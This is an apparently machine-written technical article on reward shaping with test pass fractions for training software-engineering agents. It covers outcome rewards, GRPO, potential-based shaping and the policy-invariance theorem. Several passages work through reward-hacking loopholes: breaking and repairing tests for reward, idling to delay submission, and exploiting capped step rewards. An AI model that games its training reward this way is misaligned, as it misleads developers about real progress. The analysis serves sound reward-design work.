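# Using the share of passing tests as a potential function when training software-engineering agents

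## How software-engineering agents are trained on tests

A software-engineering agent is a language model that works on a code repository over many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands, until it submits a change meant to fix a bug or add a feature. These agents have improved quickly. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 2,294 real problem reports from twelve popular Python projects, and the best model resolved 1.96% of them. By 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 96% on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of 500 tasks, according to scores listed in *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

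Developers train software-engineering agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more probable. For work in code repositories, the score usually comes from running tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), which surveys more than fifty papers, also recommends this approach. In the standard method, the program gives a single score of 0 or 1 after the agent has finished.

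### One task, from issue to submission

A task begins with an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. In SWE-bench, the average issue is 195 words long. The accompanying repository averages 438,000 lines of code, and the human-written fix changes about 33 of them.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, recorded an agent working on a typical small example. The issue asked for aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, to reject "chunked" messages, which arrive in pieces, under the old HTTP/1.0 protocol. The agent got the issue text, a copy of the repository in a sandbox, a command shell, a file editor and a submit action. Its instructions were to explore the code, reproduce the problem with a script, make the edit and then run the relevant tests already in the repository. In this rollout (one complete attempt, from the first action to submission or the end of the budget),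 the agent added a check on the protocol version without importing the constant it used, so Python raised an error. The agent then added the import and finished with a correct fix.

The agent's fix counts only if it passes the hidden tests. Jimenez and colleagues built theirs from changes that the projects' developers had already accepted. They split each change into its fix and its tests, then ran the tests before and after applying the fix. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass once the task is solved. Tests that already pass on the original code, and must still pass at the end, are called pass-to-pass tests. A regression occurs when the agent's change makes a previously passing test fail.

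The aiohttp task had 66 required tests. Before the agent made any edits, 65 passed (the pass-to-pass tests) and one failed (the fail-to-pass test). The edit with the missing import left 63 passing, so it caused at least two regressions. The final version passed all 66.

Such an imbalance is normal. SWE-bench tasks have an average of 120.8 tests, of which 9.1 are fail-to-pass. A few very large tasks raise the fail-to-pass average, and six in ten tasks have exactly one such test. Cui and colleagues say that pass-to-pass tests usually outnumber fail-to-pass tests by one or even two orders of magnitude.

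Training takes more tasks than hand-written issues can supply. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) produced over 8,100 tasks from ordinary commits (saved code changes). They generated tests where a commit had none and had a language model write the issue text from the failing tests. Xu and colleagues trained on a filtered part of that set. They kept the benchmark's added tests and the grading scripts out of the agent's sandbox, switched off its network access and erased the repository's history, because the agent might otherwise look up the real fix.

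The outcome reward is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. *SWE-RL* (2025) instead scored a model's patch by its similarity to the human-written one, which avoids running any code. But a correct patch can look quite different from the human-written one and score low for it, whereas test results don't depend on how a patch is written.

### States, actions and returns

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes the process in standard reinforcement-learning terms. The state is the complete condition of the sandbox, including its files, source code and running processes. An action is a command the model writes, and an observation is what the environment returns, such as the command's output or an error message. The agent never sees the whole state, so it chooses each action based on the history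 of its actions and observations so far.

The policy is the rule for picking actions. It gives each possible next action a probability, given the history so far. In a language model, an action's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. Training changes the policy by changing the model's parameters.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 47 steps ahead counts as 0.62 now. That distance is realistic, since Cui and colleagues logged 455,362 turns over 9,600 rollouts in one training run, or about 47 per rollout. Golubev and colleagues add up the rewards without discounting, which is equivalent to γ = 1. Every step before the last has a reward of zero,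 so the return of a rollout equals its outcome reward, apart from a penalty that they subtract from very long rollouts.

### Comparing a rollout with its siblings

A reward of 1 carries hardly any information if the model already solves the task nine times in ten, but a success on a task it almost always fails is worth reinforcing strongly. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the reward minus an estimate of the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network called a critic to make that estimate at every step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the estimate, so it doesn't need a critic.

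If four rollouts of one task get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A similar method, the leave-one-out baseline, subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and skips the division. The success gets 1 − 0 = +1 and each failure gets 0 − 1/3 = −0.33. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative advantage. A cap limits how much a single update can gain from changing these probabilities.

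GRPO and leave-one-out differ mainly in how they weight tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, gives more weight to tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Under GRPO, a single success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of four successes among eight gets +1. Under leave-one-out, the single success gets +1 and each of the four gets +0.57.

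Group sizes in practice are modest. Xu and colleagues sample 8 rollouts per task, Golubev and colleagues 10, and Cui and colleagues 16.

### When every attempt fails

Now suppose all four rollouts fail. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. The model learns nothing from the group. (The same happens when all four succeed, but there the model has less left to learn.)

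Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, a study of agents on long computer tasks, worked out how often this happens. If the model solves a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts, all of them fail with probability (1−p)^G. With p = 0.05 and G = 8 that is 0.95^8, or 66%. The same formula gives the other entries here:

| Chance of solving the task | All 8 attempts fail | All 16 attempts fail |
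|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |

Sampling more rollouts helps a lot in the bottom row and very little in the top row. On a task with a 1% success rate, it takes 230 rollouts to bring the chance that all of them fail below 10%. Rollouts are also slow. In the run that Cui and colleagues logged, the model spent an average of 327 seconds generating text for each one, so a group of 16 failures wasted about 87 minutes of generation.

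The average success rate understates how many groups fail completely, because real training sets mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model averages 20% because it solves half its tasks 40% of the time and the other half never. Then 51% of groups of eight fail completely, against 17% if every task had a 20% success rate. The chance that all G attempts at a task fail, (1−p)^G, is a convex function of the success rate p, so a mixture can never produce fewer all-fail groups than a uniform set with the same average. Xu and colleagues found that only 47.9% of their groups had any nonzero advantage under the outcome reward. A uniform set would give that figure only if every task had a success rate of about 8% (or about 92%), so it seems more likely that their set mixed tasks the model rarely solves with tasks it usually solves.

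The usual response is to discard uninformative groups. Golubev and colleagues drop rollouts with zero advantage. Cui and colleagues filter out groups with uniform results and return their tasks to the pool, allowing hard tasks more retries than easy ones. Discarding this data keeps it out of the update but doesn't recover the compute used to generate it. Hu and colleagues object that whole-group failures are most common at the start of training, when the policy is weakest. On their long tasks, an untrained open model succeeded in about 10% of attempts or fewer.

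The outcome reward is still useful. Golubev and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model that solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning it on its own successful rollouts raised that to about 20%, and reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail results then raised it to 39%. The first stage probably made the second much more workable, since a model at 20% produces far fewer empty groups than one at 11%.

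### The same credit for every step

In a group with mixed results, all the failures get the same negative advantage, however close they came to a solution. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, one of the three failures may have passed all but one test while another never opened the right file.

GRPO and leave-one-out methods give each rollout one advantage, and the standard recipe applies it to every token, so it doesn't distinguish helpful steps from unhelpful ones. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is the credit-assignment problem. Cui and colleagues note that a successful rollout may contain pointless exploration and temporary regressions, while a failed one may have located the bug correctly or even fixed part of it.

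The aiohttp rollout ended well, so the actions that broke the library with a missing import got the same positive credit as the actions that repaired it. Xu and colleagues also give the reverse case, from the numerical library NumPy. The issue asked for a version parser that could read numbers such as 10.0.1. The agent's first edit passed all eight required tests, but it then rewrote the whole pattern, broke five of the tests and finished with only three passing. It earned a reward of 0, although it would have earned 1 if it had submitted after the first edit. A training method that uses only the final reward would discourage the correct repair as much as the later rewrite.

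These errors cancel out in expectation. A habit of rewriting working code, for example, turns up more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones, so its average advantage is negative over enough attempts. But this takes many attempts, because each one provides only a single bit of feedback, spread across what Golubev and colleagues describe as thousands of tokens. Their proposed remedies include intermediate rewards, for things like passing some of the tests, and a critic that scores each step.

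### Counting the tests that pass

The required tests provide more information than the outcome reward uses. Each required test scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Xu and colleagues express the outcome reward as the product of these scores, so one failure makes it 0. The pass fraction is the average of the scores, which is the share of required tests that pass. One failure among m tests lowers it by only 1/m.

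That is enough to revive many of the dead groups. Imagine a task with ten required tests, seven of which pass on the original code, and four failed rollouts that end with 9, 8, 7 and 4 tests passing. The outcome reward is 0 for all of them and so is every advantage. With the pass fraction the rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the leave-one-out advantages are +0.27, +0.13, 0 and −0.40. The model now gets pushed towards the rollouts that repaired something and away from the one that did damage. (Whether this makes for a better agent is less clear, and Xu and colleagues saw training on the raw pass fraction collapse.)

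The final pass fraction doesn't record when tests started or stopped passing. The NumPy rollout ends at 3/8 instead of 0, but the correct edit and the destructive rewrite both get that same 3/8. In the made-up group, the rollout that ended with four tests passing may have had nine passing at some point, and its reward would be the same either way. Separating the good steps from the bad ones requires test results from partway through the rollout, so that each step can earn or lose reward according to how the pass fraction changed.

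## Turning the pass fraction into a reward that charges for broken tests

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards during training, on top of the ones that define the task, to guide the learner along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a safe form for these extra rewards. Their method starts from a potential, written Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The shaping reward for a step is the discounted potential after it minus the potential before it:

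F = γΦ(after) − Φ(before)

They proved that adding rewards of this form does not change which policies are optimal, given a condition on how a rollout ends, and they traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that don't have this form.

For a software-engineering agent, the simplest potential Φ is the fraction of required tests that pass in the repository's current state. Steps that only read files don't change Φ. The list of required tests has to stay fixed for the whole rollout, and tests that never run because a broken import stops their file from loading must still count as failures. If the denominator included only the tests that ran, the agent could raise Φ by preventing failing tests from loading.

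### Three edits to a repository with 100 tests

Suppose a task has two fail-to-pass tests and 98 pass-to-pass tests, which are fairly ordinary numbers. The 16,550 training tasks in *SWE-World* (2026) average 1.98 fail-to-pass and 42.11 pass-to-pass tests, and SWE-bench tasks average about 112 pass-to-pass tests.

The agent makes three edits. The first fixes one of the fail-to-pass tests, and the second breaks five pass-to-pass tests. The third repairs those five and fixes the remaining fail-to-pass test. With γ = 1, the rewards are:

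| State of the code | Tests passing | Φ | Reward for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 0.98 | |
| After the first edit | 99 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| After the second edit | 94 | 0.94 | −0.05 |
| After the third edit | 100 | 1.00 | +0.06 |

The three rewards add up to 0.02, the final potential minus the initial one. The rewards in any rollout add up to this difference when γ = 1, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once.

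These step rewards distinguish the good edit from the bad one in the NumPy rollout, which the final pass fraction couldn't do. The rewrite that took the code from eight passing tests to three gets 3/8 − 8/8 = −0.625, and the correct edit before it keeps the reward for its own gain. In the aiohttp rollout, the edit with the missing import gets (63 − 65)/66 = −0.030 and the repair gets +0.045.

The total shaping reward for a rollout doesn't depend on the route the agent took. Hu and colleagues use the same difference in potential, but build the potential from checkpoints in the agent's output instead of tests, and they point out that two rollouts ending in the same workspace get the same shaping reward. With tests, the total is the final pass fraction minus a constant, and the constant disappears when the algorithm compares rollouts of the same task. Giving every token the total would therefore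 be pointless, because the step rewards add information only if each step keeps its own.

### Why losses have to count

The third edit's +0.06 consists of 0.01 for the new fix and 0.05 for the five repairs. Breaking those five tests in the second edit had already subtracted 0.05, so breaking and repairing them adds up to zero, however many times the agent repeats the cycle. Cui and colleagues cite this as a protection against reward hacking, which means collecting reward without making real progress on the task.

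Without a penalty for breaking tests, the agent can gain reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing them. Suppose it gets 0.01 whenever a failing test starts to pass and loses nothing when a passing test starts to fail. It can then break five tests, earn 0.05 by repairing them, and do it again. A 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), had this problem. They rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, every move gives a reward of −1 and a move towards the goal adds 3, so one move forward and one move back give a net reward of +1. Subtracting 3 for the backward move changes the net reward to −2.

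Rewarding each test only the first time it passes would stop the cycle, since a second repair would earn nothing. But breaking tests would still carry no penalty. An edit that fixes both fail-to-pass tests but breaks fifty others would earn the full 0.02, the same as a clean fix. If the reward is the difference in Φ, that edit earns 0.02 − 0.50 = −0.48.

Another simple design rewards the agent with the current pass fraction at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a robotics paper on locomotion, contrasts this "direct" shaping with rewarding improvement. Direct shaping works badly in a code repository because Φ starts so high. An agent that changes nothing earns 0.98 per step, or about 46 over a rollout of 47 steps. An agent that makes the three edits and submits earns 0.99 + 0.94 + 1.00 = 2.93, plus 1 for solving the task. The agent does best by delaying submission as long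 as it can, and solving the task hardly affects its total reward. If the reward is instead the change in Φ, with γ = 1, an idle step earns zero.

In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a program and revise it over several turns. Their reward formula has one weight for the current pass rate and another for the change since the previous attempt. They set the first to 0 and the second to 1, so after the first attempt only changes earned or lost reward. The evidence that this helped is weak. The model solved 38.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with turn-by-turn rewards and 37.5% with only a final reward, and the turn-by-turn version also rewarded the model for writing correct tests.

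The cancellation works only if the agent can't choose its own starting point. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, trained models to answer a programming problem twice. They warn that rewarding only the improvement between answers encourages a deliberately bad first answer. Their reward adds back half of the first answer's pass ratio, so with pass ratios r₁ and r₂ the total is r₂ − 0.5r₁. This weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because failing every test and then passing every test earns 1, while passing every test both times earns 0.5. In a repository task, the agent starts from code it didn't choose and is penalized for any damage from its first edit onwards, so it can't gain by lowering the baseline first.

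With a discount factor γ below 1, an idle step no longer earns zero. At γ = 0.99 and Φ = 0.98, it earns 0.99 × 0.98 − 0.98 = −0.0098. Breaking and repairing tests still brings no advantage. If one step takes Φ from a to b and the next takes it back to a, the two rewards, with the second discounted, add up to (γ² − 1)a. This total doesn't depend on b, so two idle steps earn the same amount.

The downward drift can hide small gains, though. The first edit in the example would earn 0.99 × 0.99 − 0.98 = +0.0001 instead of +0.01. That is still about 0.01 better than idling, but the gain would be hard to see in the training logs. Subtracting the starting pass fraction from Φ, so that the original code scores 0, raises the reward for that edit to 0.0099. Cui and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both use potentials that start at 0 and take the undiscounted difference.

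### A single regression in a large suite

When the pass fraction is the potential, the penalty for breaking one test is 0.125 with eight required tests, as in the NumPy task, and 0.01 with a hundred. *DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 4,818 tasks in which the agent has to write a whole repository from its documentation. The median task has 79 tests, one in ten has 464 or more, and the largest has 8,903. Breaking one test in the largest task lowers the pass fraction by only about 0.0001, although it is enough to turn the outcome reward from 1 to 0.

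More thorough testing makes this dilution worse. For *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) collected 32,079 tasks, including the ones Cui and colleagues used to train their bug-fixing agent. They always run a project's full test suite instead of a subset chosen for the task, because the full suite catches more unintended side effects. But if the full suite adds 900 passing tests to the example, the penalty for breaking one test falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and so does the reward for fixing one.

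The drop in the pass fraction also depends on how many tests an edit breaks, which is a poor guide to how serious the mistake is. Suppose the agent mistypes an import in a file that every test loads. All 100 tests fail and Φ drops from 0.98 to 0, but Python reports the error as soon as the agent runs any test, and the repair takes one line. If the agent instead mishandles a rare input and breaks a single test, Φ drops by only 0.01, but the mistake is much easier to overlook. Either mistake fails the task if left in place, yet the penalty is 98 times as large for the one that the agent would probably have noticed anyway.

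The pass fraction dilutes progress in the same way, since the two fixes together add only 0.02. Xu and colleagues looked at patches that gained exactly one fully passing family of tests (one test function run on several inputs). The pass fraction rose by less than 0.05 for 65.9% of these patches. They also found that the average penalty for regressions was 3.71 times the average reward for progress, probably because one bad edit can break many tests at once.

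### Scoring fixes and regressions separately

Cui and colleagues reduce the dilution by keeping the two kinds of test apart. Let p be the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and b the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. What they call the verification potential is

Φ = p − 0.1 × [b > 0] − 0.5 × b

where the bracket equals 1 if any pass-to-pass test fails and 0 otherwise. The original code scores 0 and a complete solution scores 1. The lowest possible score is −0.6, for an agent that has fixed nothing and broken every pass-to-pass test. The flat 0.1 ensures that a regression costs something noticeable however large the suite is, and the 0.5 makes the cost grow with the extent of the damage.

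Over the three edits, this potential goes from 0 to 0.5, then to about 0.374, then to 1. After the second edit, five of the 98 pass-to-pass tests fail, so b = 0.051 and Φ = 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.026. The rewards for the edits are +0.5, −0.126 and +0.626. The third edit gets 0.5 for its fix and 0.126 for making the five broken tests pass again. The penalty for breaking tests and the reward for repairing them still cancel out, because Φ depends only on the current state of the code.

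The penalty for the first regression is now 0.105 instead of 0.01, about ten times as large, but it is smaller relative to the reward for a fix. With the pass fraction, breaking one test cancels out fixing one. With the new reward, fixing one of two fail-to-pass tests adds 0.5, nearly five times the penalty for a first regression. If the task has only one fail-to-pass test, the ratio is nearly ten to one. With 98 pass-to-pass tests, a first regression outweighs a fix only if the task has ten or more fail-to-pass tests, because each fix then adds 0.1 or less.

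Under the formula of Cui and colleagues, a patch that fixes both fail-to-pass tests and breaks all 98 others scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4, while leaving the code alone scores 0. The pass fraction gives that patch 0.02 and the untouched code 0.98, so it favours caution where their formula favours attempting a fix. Favouring attempts is acceptable in their setup because they keep the outcome reward alongside the potential, and such a patch gets an outcome reward of 0.

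Because the charge is flat, each pass-to-pass failure after the first adds a penalty of only 0.5/98, or about 0.005, which is half the penalty under the pass fraction. If an agent breaks five of these tests and then repairs them one at a time, the first four repairs earn about 0.005 each and the last earns 0.105. An agent that stops after four repairs therefore recovers only about a sixth of the reward it lost.

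Φ has a bigger weakness on tasks with only one fail-to-pass test, which make up six in ten tasks in SWE-bench. On these tasks p can only be 0 or 1, so until that test passes, the agent can lower Φ by breaking other tests but can't raise it above its starting value. A rollout that changes nothing therefore scores the same as one that almost finds the fix, and higher than one that almost finds it but breaks another test. The pass fraction has the same problem, and separating the two kinds of test doesn't solve it.

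In training, Cui and colleagues multiply the verification potential by 0.2, so the three edits receive rewards of +0.1, −0.025 and +0.125. These rewards supplement an outcome advantage that lies between −1 and 1. They also add a potential for finding the files that need changing, with a weight of 0.05. Their sensitivity analysis varies these two weights but not the 0.1 and 0.5 inside the formula, so it's unclear whether a larger penalty for regressions would work better.

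### Other exchange rates

As a baseline for their own method, Xu and colleagues tested another way of balancing the two kinds of test, the harmonic mean of their pass rates. This is 2fg/(f + g), where f is the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass and g is the share of pass-to-pass tests that pass. A harmonic mean is low whenever either rate is low, so the agent can't score well just by preserving what already works. The original code scores 0 because f = 0.

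This handles progress but barely penalizes single regressions. When one of the two fail-to-pass tests is fixed, breaking one of the other 98 tests lowers the score only from 0.667 to 0.664. Before the first fix, breaking tests isn't penalized because the score is already 0.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, went to the other extreme with a reward that drops to 0 if any pass-to-pass test fails. Otherwise, the reward is the share of requested checks that pass, computed once at the end of a rollout. A patch that passes three of twelve requested checks and breaks no pass-to-pass tests gets 0.25, while one that passes all twelve but breaks one of a hundred pass-to-pass tests gets 0. They argue that without this rule, partial credit lets the agent trade existing behaviour for new features, and that with it there is "no exchange rate"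 between the two.

As a potential, that rule would make the cost of a regression depend on when it happens. Over the three edits, Φ would go 0, 0.5, 0, 1. A regression would cost the agent everything it had earned so far, which is nothing before the first fix and the full 1 after the last. The other three potentials are easiest to compare from the same point, with one fail-to-pass test fixed and nothing broken:

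| Potential | Fixing the second fail-to-pass test | Breaking one pass-to-pass test | Breaking all 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass fraction | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.98 |
| Harmonic mean | +0.333 | −0.002 | −0.667 |
| Separate shares, as in Cui and colleagues | +0.5 | −0.105 | −0.6 |
| Zero after any regression, as in Mehta and colleagues | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The strict rule suits an agent that rarely breaks working tests. Kimi K2.7 Code, the model that Mehta and colleagues started from, already kept every pass-to-pass test working in 84% of its failed runs on DeepSWE, a benchmark of feature requests. A weaker model that breaks something in most attempts would get mostly zeros, which would bring back groups with no signal. Their training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, from 60.1% to 64.8%. But they ran it only once, without a comparison run that left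 out the zero rule, so the gain can't be credited to that rule in particular.

None of these formulas accounts for what else depends on the broken code, but the checkpoint potential of Hu and colleagues does. A checkpoint can't score higher than the lowest-scoring checkpoint it depends on. If an agent has completed a chain of four equally weighted checkpoints, destroying the last one lowers Φ from 1 to 0.75, and destroying the first lowers it to 0. Hu and colleagues know the dependencies because they generate their tasks from a known workflow. An ordinary test suite doesn't record which behaviours depend on which.

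### Counting tests when the repository starts empty

The tasks that Zhao and colleagues built need a different potential. The researchers remove the existing code and tests, and the agent has to write the package from its documentation. Since little or nothing works at the start, there are hardly any pass-to-pass tests, and a separate penalty for the share of old tests that regressed would cover almost no tests. Most of what the agent can break is its own earlier work.

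Cui and colleagues, who trained on 3,675 of these tasks, therefore use the number of passing tests minus the number that passed at the start. They multiply the result by 0.1, so a test that starts to pass adds 0.1 and a test that stops passing subtracts 0.1. They don't divide by the size of the suite because that would again dilute the effect of each test. With the pass fraction and the weight of 0.2 from the bug-fixing tasks, one test would have been worth 0.0025 in the median repository and 0.0004 in one with 464 tests.

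With the raw count, one regression cancels one fix, as with the pass fraction, but the penalty and the reward are both large enough to matter in any repository. But the total reward now grows with the number of tests. Building the median repository from nothing would earn up to 7.9, and building one with 464 tests would earn up to 46.4, although the larger suite may only reflect more thorough testing.

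A single step can also produce a huge reward or penalty. When the agent gets a central module to load, two hundred tests may start to pass at once, which would give a reward of 20. Cui and colleagues therefore count at most three gained tests or six lost tests per step. This keeps the reward between −0.6 and +0.3, but the rewards for breaking and repairing tests no longer cancel exactly.

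## What the invariance theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that the shaping reward leaves a task's set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers Φ assigns to the states, a property called policy invariance. The guarantee depends on gains and losses cancelling exactly, and capping the step rewards breaks that cancellation. If the training set-up meets the theorem's conditions, the pass fraction can be a crude measure of progress without changing which behaviour is best. However, one of those conditions removes the signal that developers most want from the pass fraction, which is a way to learn from groups where every rollout fails.

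### Why the optimal policies stay the same

The shortest proof adds up the shaping rewards over a rollout, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does for a rollout of N steps. The intermediate potentials cancel as they did in the three-edit example, with matching discount factors this time, and only the ends remain:

shaped return = original return + γ^N × Φ(last) − Φ(first)

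If the potential is zero at the end of every rollout, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(first), the potential of the first state. The agent can't influence Φ(first) because it hasn't acted yet.

The same sum works from any point in the rollout onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the action value, meaning the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Every continuation from s loses the same amount, so the average over continuations does too:

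Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here Q′ is the action value with shaping. The shift is the same for every action in that state, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Suppose the original code has Φ = 0.98, attempting an edit leads to a solution 30% of the time, and submitting at once never does. Without shaping, the action values are 0.30 for editing and 0 for submitting. With shaping, they are −0.68 and −0.98, so editing is still better by 0.30.

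Ng and colleagues gave another proof, based on the Bellman equation, that also covers tasks that never end. The equation sets the value of an action equal to its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. They also noted that shaping shifts values by −Φ(s) for any policy. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best possible return therefore still falls 0.05 short after shaping, which is reassuring because training rarely reaches an optimum.

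The converse also holds: if nothing is known about the task, potential-based shaping is the only safe kind of added reward, because any other kind makes a worse policy optimal in some tasks. For one particular task, more changes are harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all of them, but using that description requires knowing which actions are optimal in each state, and a developer who already knew that would have no need to train an agent.

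### What the theorem requires

First, Φ must depend only on the state. The pass fraction qualifies if the same code always gives the same test results and the tests stay fixed. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 proof that the guarantee also holds if the potential changes during training.

The theorem doesn't cover the capped reward that Cui and colleagues use for building repositories, because the reward for regaining a set of tests depends on how many steps the agent takes. An agent could exploit this by breaking tests and then repairing them slowly. Breaking ten tests in one step gives a reward of −0.6, because only six losses count. Repairing them over four steps, at most three at a time, gives 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. The agent ends up with the code it started from and a net reward of 0.4, and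 it can repeat the cycle.

The guarantee still holds for a software-engineering agent, which sees only the history of its commands and their output, although the original proof assumes that the agent sees the state. The sum telescopes in each rollout regardless of what the agent sees, so after a given history, shaping lowers every action value by the same amount, the average of Φ over the states possible given that history.

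Second, the discount factor in the shaping reward must match the one in the return. Suppose the return uses γ = 0.99 but the shaping reward is the plain difference Φ(after) − Φ(before). An agent that submits the untouched code at once gets a shaping reward of −0.98 when its potential drops to zero. If it idles for 46 steps first, that −0.98 is discounted to −0.62, so idling raises its return by 0.36 without any change to the code. With matching discounts, shaping contributes −0.98 to the return in both cases. The undiscounted differences in the previous section are fine as long as the return is undiscounted too.

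At γ = 1, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state, after which it can earn no more reward. Limits on steps and tokens meet this requirement because they end a rollout even if the agent never submits.

The third condition is that the potential must be zero at the end of a finite rollout. Grześ shows why with a state that has two exits. One gives a reward of 0 and leads to an end state with Φ = 1,000. The other gives a reward of 100 and leads to an end state with Φ = 10. If the starting state has Φ = 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the exit with no reward has the higher shaped reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.10.

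Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward of the last step to zero. This doesn't work, because the same difference in potential can arise one step earlier. The mistake is easy to make in a code repository because submitting doesn't change any files. A program that only measures the change in Φ therefore gives the submission a shaping reward of zero, and the agent keeps all the potential it has built up. To satisfy the theorem, the program has to subtract the full current potential when the agent submits.

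In the task with 100 tests, the three edits earned +0.01, −0.05 and +0.06. Submitting the solved code then earns 0, the outcome reward of 1 minus the potential of 1, so the whole rollout earns 0.02. An agent that submits the untouched code earns −0.98. Solving the task therefore earns exactly 1 more, as it does without shaping.

A submission reward of exactly 0 is awkward, though, because it gives a learner that doesn't yet look far ahead no incentive to finish. Müller and Kudenko keep their potential below 0.9 when the goal reward is 1, so that reaching the goal always earns a positive reward.

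### A head start for learners that keep values

The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't cover how quickly a learner finds that policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) clarifies how shaping affects learning by comparing two learners that keep a table of estimated action values. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

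When both learners go through the same experiences, their tables change by identical amounts. An update moves an entry towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The first learner gets γΦ(after) − Φ(before) as part of its reward, and the second gets the same two terms from the values already in its table. Both learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between action values, as they do in most common methods.

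Shaping is therefore equivalent to giving the learner an initial guess of each state's value, which it corrects with experience. The ideal guess is the state's true value under the best policy. With a pass-or-fail reward and no discounting, that value is the probability of eventually solving the task from that state. The pass fraction is a poor estimate of this probability. It can be 0.98 for untouched code from which the agent may solve the task only one time in twenty, and 0 for code with a mistyped import that the agent could fix in a minute.

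Shaping can fail to help even when the potential equals the true values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Müller and Kudenko tested such a potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When the table entries started at −1 or 1, the agent hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. Starting them at 0 worked much better, and starting them at 0.01 worked better still. The optimal policy was the same in every case.

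A discount factor γ below 1 can make the shaping reward for a small improvement negative. With 198 of 200 tests passing and γ = 0.99, getting one more to pass earns a shaping reward of about −0.005. Idling earns about −0.01, so the fix is better, but the agent has to try both to find that out.

Wiewiora's equivalence covers Q-learning and related methods that update value estimates step by step. GRPO and the leave-one-out method don't keep value estimates, so the potential has no initial guess to improve. They learn by comparing rollouts, and whether shaping affects that comparison depends on the value of Φ at the end of each rollout.

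### The choice at the end of a rollout

All rollouts in a group start from the same repository, so they have the same initial potential. With a zero terminal potential and no discounting, each rollout's total reward is its outcome reward minus that constant. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, so the advantages are the same as without shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if all initial states have the same potential and terminal states have zero potential, shaping preserves the ranking of complete rollouts and every preference between probability distributions over rollouts.

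In the made-up group from earlier, all four rollouts start with 7 of ten tests passing and fail, ending with 9, 8, 7 and 4 passing. With a zero terminal potential, each rollout has a total reward of −0.7 and an advantage of 0, so the group still provides no learning signal after shaping.

Shaping can change only the credit for individual steps, and the gain there is smaller than it looks. Many training methods credit a step with its return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. Because the shaping rewards telescope, this sum equals the outcome reward minus the potential before the step. Suppose an agent makes only the first two edits from the 100-test example and then submits, for an outcome reward of 0. Its potential goes from 0.98 to 0.99 to 0.94, and the returns-to-go are −0.98 for the first edit, −0.99 for the second and −0.94 for the submission. The second edit broke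 five tests, but its return-to-go would still be −0.99 if it had broken none or fifty.

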